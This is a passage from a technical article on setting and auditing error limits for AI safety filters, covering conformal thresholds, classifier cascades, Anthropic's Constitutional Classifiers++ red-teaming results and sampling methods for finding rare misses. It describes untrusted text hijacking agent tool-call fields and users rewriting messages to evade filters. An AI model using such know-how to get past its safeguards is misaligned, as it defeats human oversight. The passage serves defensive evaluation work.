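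In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied a conformal rule to false blocks. They asked three language models to score emails as legitimate or as phishing and spam, and set a 1% limit on the share of legitimate emails flagged. For each model, they compared a threshold tuned on validation data with a conformal one calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails.

| Model | Distinct scores | False flags, tuned | False flags, conformal | Recall, tuned | Recall, conformal |
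|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Claude's excess is too large to be chance in a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. The more likely cause is that many emails share the same score, so the threshold can only move in large steps. Ties also cause trouble for the conformal rule, which had to stop at a step far below the limit for GPT-4o, and recall fell sharply. Averaging three GPT-4o runs per email produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with 0.5% false flags. A deployer that uses a general language model as its filter should therefore check how many distinct scores the model produces before setting a strict limit.

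### One guarantee per category

A single 5% limit for all harmful messages would still let the example service miss every weapons request. Class-conditional calibration prevents this by choosing each class's threshold from that class's examples alone. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the general form, Mondrian calibration, for any division of the data into groups by input, label or both. A group could be all harmful messages, all weapons requests or all weapons requests in Hindi, so it can match any cell in the deployer's plan.

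A separate guarantee for each category may hold only on average, and it doesn't ensure that all the guarantees hold at the same time. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), which checks passport-style photos against 14 criteria, states both limits of its own method. To get high confidence in every category at once, a deployer has to run the umbrella algorithm in each category with the Bonferroni correction.

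When examples are too scarce for that, *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) discusses controlling an average across categories instead. This helps rare categories, but with 12 equally weighted categories and a 5% limit on the average, one category could still have a miss rate of 60%.

Separate thresholds work best when the classifier gives each category its own score, because nobody knows the true category of an incoming message. If the classifier gives only one score, the deployer can calibrate a threshold for each category and use the lowest. This meets every category's floor, but the category whose floor is hardest to meet then determines how many harmless messages the filter blocks.

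### Separate limits for the parts of a tool call

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in AI agents. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands with named fields, such as the amount and account in a payment. Untrusted text that the agent has read might reasonably affect the body of an email, but it should never decide who receives a payment. The paper assigns each field a role, such as content, target (where the action goes), command or credential. It counts a violation when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the safeguard lets the change through.

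Let p be a role's share of all fields and V the violation rate among that role's fields. An overall limit of α guarantees only that V ≤ α/p, as with harm categories. Target fields made up about 12% of fields in the tests, so an overall limit of 1% would allow up to roughly 8% of target fields to be violated.

Someone who controls only the overall rate has to reduce it to α × p, or 0.12% here, to guarantee V ≤ α for that role. The proof compares two situations with identical scores and the same total number of violations. The violations are all in target fields in the first situation and all in content fields in the second. A safeguard that uses only totals can't distinguish the two, so it has to be strict enough for the first even when it is in the second.

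On one benchmark, a safeguard with a 10% overall limit had an overall violation rate of 2.9%, but it let through every attacked target field. With a 1% limit for target fields and a separate threshold for each role, the violation rate for those fields was between 0% and 0.3% across six language models.

Role-specific thresholds reduced agents' task completion to 9.9% when the safeguard rejected suspicious calls, compared with 27.4% under the overall limit and 35.1% with no safeguard. Part of the difference comes from comparing a strict limit with a loose one. Replacing suspicious values with trusted ones, instead of rejecting the call, raised completion to 25.2%. All these figures come from replayed recordings, so they don't show how an agent would have responded to a blocked call.

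Credentials were too rare to certify separately. The calibration sets had at most 22 credential fields, and with 22 examples even the conformal rule can't certify a rate below 1/(22 + 1), or 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues merged credentials with targets and commands, and they state that the resulting 1% guarantee covers the merged group, not credentials alone.

Most of the benefit seems to come simply from having separate thresholds. When Rahman and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed and changed the conditions, role-specific thresholds met a 2% limit every time, with or without the conformal correction, while a single conformal threshold met it 57.5% of the time.

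The limit's denominator includes fields that nobody attacked, so a safeguard that does nothing could meet the limit where attacks are rare. This made little difference in the benchmarks, where roughly 85% to 94% of target fields were attacked. Rahman and colleagues also describe a version that counts only attacked fields, which is the equivalent of the miss rate and the better basis for a floor.

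### Leaving some messages undecided

Separate calibration can't make a single threshold meet two incompatible limits. The example classifier has no threshold that misses at most 5% of self-harm messages and also blocks at most 0.2% of harmless ones. The service can meet both limits by using two thresholds and leaving messages that score between them undecided.

Suppose the filter blocks everything above the high threshold, allows everything below the low one, and holds the rest:

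| | Blocked | Undecided | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm (250 a day) | 225 | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless (999,000 a day) | 1,499 | 5,994 | 991,507 |

The filter now wrongly allows 2% of self-harm messages and wrongly blocks 0.15% of harmless ones, but it leaves 6,014 messages a day undecided. If the service answers them all, the miss rate goes back up to 10%. If it blocks them all, the false-block rate rises to 0.75%. Reviewing them by hand would take 16 people.

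A deployer can find the two thresholds by running the umbrella algorithm twice, once on harmful examples for the lower threshold and once on harmless examples for the upper one. If the upper threshold is below the lower one, any single threshold between them meets both limits. The chance of exceeding either limit is at most the sum of the two δ values.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, use a stricter definition of the error rates. They count only the items that the filter decides:

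selective miss rate = harmful allowed / (harmful allowed + harmful blocked)

selective false-block rate = harmless blocked / (harmless blocked + harmless allowed)

Otherwise, a filter could meet any limit by leaving almost every message undecided. In the table above, the selective miss rate is 5/230, or 2.2%. This rate is never lower than the share of all harmful messages that the filter allows. A filter that meets a selective limit therefore also meets the ordinary one, before anyone deals with the undecided messages.

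Rava and Gang's procedure tries every pair of thresholds that the calibration scores allow. For each pair, it counts decisions and errors among the harmful and the harmless examples separately, and it keeps the pair only if both error counts are convincingly low. It then combines the remaining pairs to make the undecided zone as small as possible. Testing thousands of pairs would normally require a severe correction, because some bad pairs would pass by luck. Rava and Gang avoid this by proving that, for each class, one random process bounds the test results of all the bad pairs together. They can calculate exactly how often that process would reach the pass mark, which ensures that both error limits hold jointly with the chosen confidence.

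In simulations with 10% limits and 95% confidence, the procedure exceeded a limit in at most 0.54% of runs. An earlier method, which chooses thresholds so that the observed error rates equal the limits, left fewer items undecided but exceeded at least one limit in 35.5% to 77.3% of runs.

The share of items left undecided depends on how well the scores separate the classes. When two bell curves overlapped moderately, the procedure left 42.2% of items undecided, against 19.4% for an ideal rule that knew the true curves. With the curves further apart, the figures were 1.7% and zero. Rava and Gang also used real data to predict whether 6,172 people in Florida would reoffend. The procedure left 64.0% of cases undecided when both error limits were 25%, and 95.8% when both were 20%. An undecided zone is therefore useful when a classifier is already good and has trouble with only a few messages,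 but with a weak classifier it mostly shows that the limits are out of reach.

### Passing uncertain messages to a second classifier

The example service could send its 6,014 undecided messages to a slower, more accurate classifier. If the second classifier blocks 18 of the 20 harmful messages in this group and 5% of the harmless ones (about 300), the combined system misses 7 self-harm messages a day (2.8%) and blocks 1,799 harmless ones (0.18%). It then meets both limits without reviewers.

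In the simpler cascade that Anthropic uses, the first stage never blocks anything itself. A harmful message gets through if either stage misses it, and the system blocks a harmless one only if both stages flag it:

system miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

system false-block rate = f₁ × f₂

Here m₁ and f₁ are the first stage's miss rate and false-flag rate, and m₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates on the messages it receives. Suppose the first stage misses 1% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones, and the second misses 2% of the harmful messages it receives and blocks 2% of the harmless ones. The system then misses 2.98% of all harmful messages and wrongly blocks 0.1% of all harmless ones. The second stage can't catch harmful messages that the first stage misses, so the first stage's threshold should be low.

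The second stage's rates have to be measured on messages that the first stage passed on. A harmless message that one classifier wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by another, so multiplying two false-block rates from an ordinary test set would underestimate the cascade's false-block rate.

A deployer can still use the umbrella algorithm for the whole system. To do so, the deployer keeps the first stage's settings fixed, gives the lowest possible score to any calibration example that this stage allows, and then chooses the second stage's threshold as before. With 200 examples and a 5% limit, the system can miss at most four. If the first stage misses five or more, no setting of the second stage will meet the limit.

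### The results for Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's newer weapons safeguard is a cascade of this kind. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that monitors the main model's internal activity while the model writes an answer. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier for scoring. The system then combined both scores and flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of those that reached the second stage.

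Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the earlier system, an 87% reduction. The two numbers measure different things, though. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, 0.38% was the increase in the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 conversations, which amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's announcement of that system described the increase as not statistically significant. The newer paper also measured its own version of the earlier system on production traffic, which makes for a fairer comparison:

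| System | Queries refused | Red-team attempts | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| First two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final system, with probe | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

On this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its clearest advantage is that it needs about one fortieth of the extra computing power that the single exchange classifier does.

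For the red-teaming, Anthropic paid people to try to defeat each system. A strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if, on more than five of eight forbidden questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one such strategy, but none that worked on all eight questions.

This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but weaker evidence that it is harder to defeat than the others. If its true vulnerability rate were the same as the earlier design's, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The vulnerability rate also can't be used as a miss rate to check a floor such as "miss no more than 2%", because testers search for weaknesses and repeat what nearly works, so their attempts aren't a representative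 sample of harmful messages.

### What a refusal rate says about false blocks

Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of all queries, harmful ones included. A refusal rate like this is easy to measure because nobody has to label anything, and it puts limits on the false-block rate:

refusal rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-block rate

If every refusal were a mistake, the first term would be zero, so the false-block rate can't exceed the refusal rate divided by (1 − prevalence). Even if 1% of Anthropic's traffic were harmful, its false-block rate would be at most 0.0505%. If the filter caught every harmful message, the false-block rate would be at its minimum, (refusal rate − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence). The example service refuses 0.5885% of messages and has a prevalence of 0.1%, so the bounds are 0.489% and 0.589%, and its true false-block rate of 0.5% falls between them.

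This check can replace a labelled sample when the upper bound is already below the floor. But it gives no information about misses and, like any overall rate, can hide a much higher rate in a small group.

### The assumption behind every guarantee

All these methods assume that the harmful messages in the calibration set and future harmful messages behave like random draws from the same population. The same must hold separately for harmless messages. If clinicians wrote the self-harm examples, the guarantee covers only messages like theirs.

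When the deployer calibrates each class separately, the error limits still hold if only prevalence changes, but they can fail if the kind of message changes. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false flag rate rose to 2.1%, above the 1% limit. In theory, the excess is no larger than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new populations. With a distance of 3 percentage points, a 5% limit becomes 8%. But nobody can measure that distance reliably for open-ended text, so the bound is more useful for warning of the risk than for adjusting the limit.

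The classifier must also stay the same. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the whole scoring system before calibration, and recalibrating on fresh examples after any change to the model or its prompt. If a deployer tries five classifiers on one calibration set and keeps the one that looks best, the stated confidence level no longer holds, because the same examples were used to choose the classifier. The deployer should choose between classifiers on other data and use the calibration set only for the one it chooses.

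Finding enough harmful examples is often the hardest part, and the next section deals with it. The assumption that future harmful messages will resemble the calibration set is least safe when people rewrite messages to get past the filter, since they will change them in whatever way lowers their scores.

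## Checking the floors when labelled examples are scarce

Once the deployer has fixed a threshold, an auditor has to check whether the filter meets its limits on live traffic. The arithmetic is much the same as in calibration, but labelled examples are harder to get. A few thousand labels are usually enough to check false blocks, but checking misses by labelling random messages could take millions.

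### How many labels a limit requires

Suppose an auditor tests n harmful messages and the filter misses x of them. The exact upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to x, = δ

where δ is 5% for a confidence level of 95%. The left side is the chance of seeing x misses or fewer if the true miss rate is p. If the true rate were above the bound, so few misses would occur less than 5% of the time. When the filter misses nothing, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. At 99% it is about 4.6/n.

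With no errors seen, 299 harmful examples support a miss rate of at most 1%, and 2,995 harmless ones support a false-block rate of at most 0.1%. Every error raises the number needed:

| Errors seen | Examples for a 5% limit | For a 1% limit | For a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

An auditor who collects only the minimum number of examples will often fail a good filter. If the limit is 5% and the filter's true miss rate is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 examples and passing. Its chance of passing rises to 70% with 181 examples and up to four misses allowed, and to 90% with 311 examples and up to nine misses allowed.

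Smaller samples can still give a rough estimate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends about 100 known positives for testing a scanner that looks for problems in records of AI agents' work. If the scanner finds 85% of them, the margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points either way. A test of that size would reveal a badly failing filter, but its margin of error is far too wide to check a limit of 2% or 5%.

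### Why misses cost more to find than false blocks

Every false block is among the 5,885 messages that the example filter blocks each day, so the auditor can sample from those. If the auditor labels 300 at random, about 255 will be harmless, which puts the false-block rate between 0.48% and 0.52%. A random sample of 3,000 messages from all traffic would contain only about 15 false blocks and give a wider range, roughly 0.3% to 0.8%.

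The filter lets through 994,115 messages, of which 110 are misses, or about one in 9,000. Labelling 10,000 of these messages at random would find about one miss on average, and a third of the time it would find none. Finding none would show very little, because by the rule of three, 3/10,000 of the passed messages, or 298, could still be harmful. Since the filter caught 890 harmful messages, the miss rate could be as high as 298/(298 + 890), or 25%.

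The auditor can't save effort by testing the filter on harmful messages from blocked traffic, because the filter has already caught all of them. Labelling random messages until enough harmful ones turn up is also impractical. The weapons limit of 2% at 99% confidence needs 228 examples, and at 50 weapons requests per million messages, the auditor would have to label about 4.6 million messages to find them.

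Using examples written by specialists avoids this search, and for rare categories it is usually the only affordable way to show that a filter meets its limit. But the auditor still has to sample live traffic to find kinds of harm the specialists didn't think of.

### A stratified estimate worked in full

Stratified sampling reduces the search by dividing the passed traffic into parts, called strata, and labelling each at its own rate. If stratum h has N messages and the auditor finds x harmful ones among n labels, the estimated number of misses and its variance are

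M = Σ Nₕ × xₕ / nₕ

variance = Σ Nₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ)

where p is the share of the stratum that is harmful. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when

nₕ is proportional to Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

This is Neyman allocation, which gives more labels to strata that are large or that mix harmful and harmless messages. But the auditor needs p for each stratum before labelling anything. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider this generally infeasible for monitoring and divide the labels in proportion to stratum size instead.

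An auditor could also guess p from the filter's scores. Say the auditor of the example service can afford 5,000 labels and sorts the passed messages into three strata by score. The guesses lead to allocations of 908, 1,984 and 2,108, which the auditor rounds:

| Score | Messages | Guessed share harmful | N√(p(1 − p)) | Labels | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 4,115 | 1 in 100 | 409 | 1,000 | 10 | 41 |
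| Middle | 40,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 894 | 2,000 | 1 | 20 |
| Low | 950,000 | 1 in a million | 950 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 994,115 | | 2,253 | 5,000 | 11 | 61 |

With the measured shares, the three strata contribute 127, 380 and 0 to the variance, for a total of 507. The square root gives a standard error of about 22.5, so the usual 95% interval is 61 ± 44, or 17 to 105 missed messages. With 890 caught, the estimated miss rate is 6.4%, with a range of 1.9% to 10.6%. Labelling 5,000 messages at random would give a standard error of about 148, so stratification appears to have reduced the standard error by a factor of more than six.

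### How sampling by score overlooks a collapsed category

The true number of misses, 110, is outside that interval. All 50 weapons requests are in the low stratum, because a filter that can't recognise a category gives its messages low scores. With 2,000 labels spread over 950,000 messages, the chance of finding none of the 50 is about 90%.

The variance formula makes this worse because it treats the low stratum, where all 2,000 labels were the same, as having no uncertainty. The design's actual standard error is about 156, slightly higher than under random sampling. In the one audit in ten that finds a weapons request in that stratum, the message counts as 475, and the estimate rises above 500.

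The rule of three gives a more realistic answer. Finding no harmful messages in 2,000 labels still allows for up to about 1,425 misses in the low stratum, so the audit hasn't ruled out a miss rate above 60%. Even if the auditor had known the true shares, Neyman allocation would have put 84% of the labels in the low stratum, and the standard error would still have been about 115.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured this problem on real data. They used automatic scores to decide which answers from 19 question-answering systems people should check. For one system, the scores implied that almost every answer in the highest-scoring stratum was properly supported by evidence, but people agreed for only 77%. Using the scores reduced that stratum's share from 25 labels to five, and the estimate's mean squared error was 72% higher than with proportional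 allocation. The same method reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, in one case by half, so scores can be a good guide when they reflect where people's verdicts vary.

Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with score strata and proportional allocation. This is safe, but it wouldn't help much with rare misses. In the example, it would put almost 4,800 of the 5,000 labels in the low stratum, and the estimate would be about as imprecise as one from random sampling.

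The auditor can also stop any stratum's share of the labels from falling too far. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant of 0.75 to the square root in the allocation formula. The square root is never more than 0.5, so messages in the hardest stratum are at most 1.25/0.75, or 1.67, times as likely to get a label as those in the easiest. On four benchmarks of ordinary questions, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling and saved 22.9% of labels on average. But the low stratum in the example already had 40% of the labels, so the auditor instead needs a signal that separates the weapons requests from the other 950,000 messages.

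### Importance sampling and active testing

Instead of forming strata, an auditor can give each message its own probability q of selection at each draw. This is importance sampling, and it corrects for the uneven selection by dividing by q:

M = (1/n) × Σ zᵢ / qᵢ

where z is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. A message that was three times as likely to enter the sample counts a third as much. The estimate is right on average as long as no harmful message has a selection probability of zero.

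Pinterest has used this method every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. It selects items with a probability proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

where the small constant ε ensures that even items with very low scores can enter the sample. In three policy areas, samples contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as large a share of violations as samples weighted by views alone.

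Relying too heavily on the score when selecting messages undoes the gain. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, weighting selection by the score made the interval 46% narrower, but weighting it by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score less accurate, the interval widened by 27% to 63%, though the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. A collapsed category is a harder case because its messages are the least likely to be selected and therefore have the largest weights in the estimate.

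Whenever Pinterest updates its scoring model, it checks its estimates by comparing samples drawn with the old and new scores. It can also draw a sample without using the score. An auditor could use a score-free sample to look for a collapse, but the sample would have to be large. Pinterest can produce 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per policy because a language model does most of the labelling.

Stratified importance sampling, the method that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro propose, combines the two designs. It divides the labels among strata in proportion to size, then selects items by score within each stratum:

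error rate = Σ Wₕ × (1/nₕ) × Σ zᵢ × (1/Nₕ) / qᵢ

W is the stratum's share of all items, z marks a classification error, and q is the selection probability within the stratum. The next table shows the factor by which mean squared error fell compared with random sampling. A value of 6.3 means that 500 labels gave an estimate about as accurate as 3,200 labels on randomly sampled items would.

| Data and error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Combined |
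|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data, 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Proprietary data, 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis, 2.46% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 18.88% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling, and adding strata corrected that. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combined method beats plain stratification only if it reduces variance in some strata by more than it increases variance in others, which may not happen when the scores are badly wrong. Even in the proprietary data, errors were about 40 times as common as misses are in the example's passed traffic.

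Active testing goes further by letting a second model, the surrogate, predict where the tested model is likely to be wrong. The auditor draws one item at a time, favouring those with a high predicted loss, which is a numerical measure of error. The estimate is the average of v × loss over the n labelled items, and the k-th item has the weight

vₖ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − k) × (1/((N − k + 1) × qₖ) − 1)

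where N is the number of items available. If every remaining item is equally likely to be next, q is 1/(N − k + 1), the weight is 1, and the result is an ordinary average.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation active testing needs enough to make it practical for large models. Their surrogate was a language model, sometimes much smaller than the one being tested, given a few labelled examples in its prompt and no further training. On text classification tasks that included hate speech, the method typically reduced estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. However, the approximate 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time, so they aren't reliable enough for an auditor to certify a 95% floor. In one setting the method did badly because many of the labels were wrong.

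The weights are a weakness here too. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that versions of this method adapted to longer answers did no better than random sampling. An item could receive a huge weight and dominate the estimate when the surrogate was confident about it and the tested model was not.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, reduce this risk by using cheap predictions from another model. They replace each loss ℓ with

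ℓ − λ × (predicted loss − average predicted loss)

The subtracted part averages zero over all the items, so the estimate is still right on average for any fixed λ. The remainder is usually smaller than the original loss, so large weights distort the estimate less. The method also picks items more often when this remainder is likely to be large. In tests with 500 labels on four regression and two image data sets, it almost always had a lower error than random sampling or ordinary active testing. Ordinary active testing did worse than random sampling on the image data sets because its surrogate predicted the losses badly. None of these tests involved errors as rare as one in 9,000.

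### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference also uses a second model, but as a cheap labeller. The model labels every message, people label a small random sample, and the difference between the two in the sample corrects the machine's average:

estimate = average machine label, all messages + average (human label − machine label), sample

Suppose the machine labels 2% of all messages harmful. If its rate on the human-labelled sample is 0.5 percentage points higher than the human rate, the estimate is 1.5%. Poor machine labels widen the confidence interval but don't bias the estimate. A variant called PPI++ multiplies the machine's contribution by a factor λ, which shrinks towards zero when the machine's labels are uninformative.

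In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) present GLIDE, an open-source library of these methods. They tested it on 568 conversations with AI assistants. Experts had judged 52.5% of the conversations risky, while a language model used as a judge classified about 65.5% as risky. Estimates corrected with 100 human labels were as precise as estimates from 143 to 157 human labels alone. GLIDE's standard intervals need about 50 human labels per stratum, and below that it uses resampling.

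The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between human and machine labels. With unlimited machine labels, n human labels give about the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone. In the test by Merad and colleagues, ρ was 0.59, so the formula gives 153 for every 100 human labels, in line with their results.

Rare misses are a much less favourable case. Suppose a second model reads all 994,115 passed messages and flags 5,000 of them, including 80 of the 110 misses. It finds most of the misses, but 4,920 of its flags are false, so ρ is only about 0.11 and the flags help about as much as 1% more human labels would. They are much more useful for deciding which messages people should label.

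### Signals from outside the classifier

If the auditor of the example service labels 2,500 of those 5,000 flagged messages, about 40 will be harmful messages that the filter missed. This gives an estimate of 80 misses among all the flagged messages, with a standard error of about 9, so the filter misses at least about 62 harmful messages a day. If 45 of the 80 are weapons requests, the auditor will see about 22 of them, enough to make the collapse obvious.

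The auditor could use the other 2,500 labels on the 989,115 unflagged messages, but would probably find none of the 30 misses among them. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with almost 1,200 misses. An auditor can therefore use a second model to find a failure with few labels, but not to show that a filter meets its floor.

The second model may also fail on the same category. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model overlapped in 52% of their findings, and reviews by different models overlapped in 37% to 46%. Choosing a model from another developer should help, but perhaps less than an auditor would hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error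 Across Models* (2026) found that combining model families lowered the correlation of errors but didn't remove the models' shared blind spot. If both models call a message harmless, their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

The classifier's internal activity can contain information that its score doesn't. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained small probes on this activity to estimate whether each verdict was wrong under the deployer's policy. They used separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, because a "safe" verdict is wrong only when the classifier has missed something unsafe. Across three classifiers and two data sets, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had let through. The probes also detected ten harm categories left out of their training, but typically only when the new category had reached about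 11.5% of traffic. Weapons requests are 0.005% of the example's traffic, so although the results are encouraging about the signal in the classifier's activity, they give little evidence that probes would detect such rare harms.

User reports don't depend on any model, but they over-represent harms that have a victim in the conversation. Someone who receives harassment may report it, while someone who asked for weapons instructions and got them has no reason to. Dobi and colleagues gave the same explanation for gaps in Pinterest's reports, and found that confirmed reports were only weakly correlated with the measured share of violations.

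An auditor can combine two signals to estimate how many misses neither found, but the estimate will be too low if both signals pick up the obvious misses, because they then overlap more than independent signals would. Suppose there are 110 misses in total. People check all 5,000 flagged messages and confirm 80 misses, while users report 22, of which 20 are also among the 80. Treating the signals as independent gives an estimated total of about 80 × 22/20 = 88.

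Appeals provide evidence about false blocks but none about misses. Each appeal that a reviewer upholds is a confirmed false block, so the total gives a minimum. If the example service upholds 200 a day, its false-block rate is at least 0.02%, which is too low a minimum to show whether the service meets a limit of 0.5%. People who asked an embarrassing health question, or who can't easily write an appeal in the service's main language, may leave without appealing. A rise in appeals from one group is a good reason to sample that group's blocked messages, but a low number doesn't show that the group has few false blocks.

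### Borrowing evidence from other categories

When a category has very few examples, a hierarchical model can supplement them with evidence from the others. It assumes that the miss rates of all categories come from a common distribution. With a beta distribution, the estimate for a category with x misses in n examples is

(x + a) / (n + a + b)

where a and b describe the other categories. If those miss about 5% and don't differ much, a might be 2 and b might be 38. This has the same effect as adding 40 imaginary examples with two misses.

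For a typical category, this tightens the upper bound on the miss rate. If a filter catches all 20 examples, the exact bound is 13.9%, while the model's is about 7.8%. The main objection is that the method assumes the new category resembles the others, which is what an auditor looking for a collapse wants to test. The table below compares this model with one that allows a 5% chance that a category is unlike the rest and could have any miss rate.

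| Misses in the category's own test | Raw miss rate | Simple model | Model that allows for a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 12% | 78% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 24% | 92% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 58% | 98% |

When the classifier misses all three examples in a category, the simple model estimates an unremarkable miss rate of 12%. The other model's estimate for the healthy category is almost the same as the simple model's, but it reveals the failure immediately, so a deployer that uses a hierarchical model should choose this kind.

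Even then, the model is better for deciding where to collect more labels than for certifying that a floor is met. The category with 20 examples would pass a 10% limit under the simple model, but mostly because of how the filter performs on other kinds of harm. The auditor should base the verdict on the category's own exact bounds and publish the raw counts next to any smoothed estimate.

### Met, not met or not enough evidence

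An exact lower bound works like the upper bound in reverse. It is the miss rate at which x misses or more would occur with probability δ. Together, the two bounds lead to one of three verdicts:

- **Met**, if the upper bound is at or below the limit.
- **Not met**, if the lower bound is above the limit.
- **Not enough evidence**, if the limit is between the bounds.

Suppose the auditor tests the example service's current filter and the new weapons classifier that the service needs. Each bound uses the confidence level in the requirement table, which is 99% for weapons and 95% for the rest.

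| Floor | Test result | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, miss at most 10% | 16 of 300 missed | 3.4% | 8.0% | Met |
| Self-harm, miss at most 5% | 20 of 200 missed | 6.7% | 14.2% | Not met |
| Weapons (new classifier), miss at most 2% | 0 of 100 missed | 0% | 4.5% | Not enough evidence |
| All refusals, block at most 0.5% of harmless messages | 50 of 10,000 blocked | 0.39% | 0.63% | Not enough evidence |

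It takes far fewer examples to show that a filter fails badly than to show that it meets its limit. If a filter misses the first two weapons requests in a test, that is enough to conclude with 99% confidence that it exceeds a 2% limit, because a filter at the limit would miss both in only one of 2,500 tests. Showing that a filter meets the limit at the same confidence takes at least 228 examples.

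More labels would probably settle the weapons case, but not the refusals case. The filter's true false-block rate is 0.5%, exactly at its limit, so most samples of any size will be inconclusive. The service would have to lower the rate to pass reliably.

Sandoval and Topcu use a similar sequence for repairing a classifier when traffic changes. They accept a repair if recall and false blocks both stay within set tolerances of their earlier values. Otherwise they label more examples, and if the budget runs out, they retrain the classifier. With a limited label budget, 79 of 100 repairs passed, and with all the available data, 87 did.

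An auditor who keeps adding examples until the filter passes gives it several chances to pass by luck. One remedy is to set the number of tests beforehand and apply the Bonferroni correction. With two tests, each at a 2.5% significance level, the minimum number of examples for a 5% error limit rises from 59 to 72. GLIDE also provides bounds for large samples that remain valid however many times the auditor checks.

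The deployer should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is insufficient, because it has the traffic and decides how many labels to pay for. If the auditor or the users had to prove a failure, a deployer could protect itself by testing very little. For instance, if a filter misses 20% of harmful messages, a test on ten harmful examples would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing that it exceeds a 5% limit.

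This rule could hurt the people it should protect. A deployer that can't find enough examples in a small language might stop offering the service in that language, or block far more of the messages written in it. For less dangerous categories, a reasonable compromise is to let the service operate until a fixed deadline, with a labelling budget and a safeguard such as human review. If the evidence is still insufficient at the deadline, the floor counts as not met. There is less reason to allow this extra time for false blocks, because labelled examples of those are easy to get except in groups that the service can't easily identify.

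For weapons, the floor should count as unmet from the start. The example service should still switch to the new classifier at once, because its present filter misses every weapons request. But it should keep additional restrictions on answers about weapons until the new classifier has caught another 128 examples without a miss. If the classifier misses one, the service will need 330 examples in total.

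## When labels are wrong or users adapt to the filter

The verdicts in the last section depend on the labels being correct and on future messages resembling the ones tested. If either condition fails, an auditor can calculate everything correctly and still approve a bad filter or fail a good one.

### How labelling errors distort a rare rate

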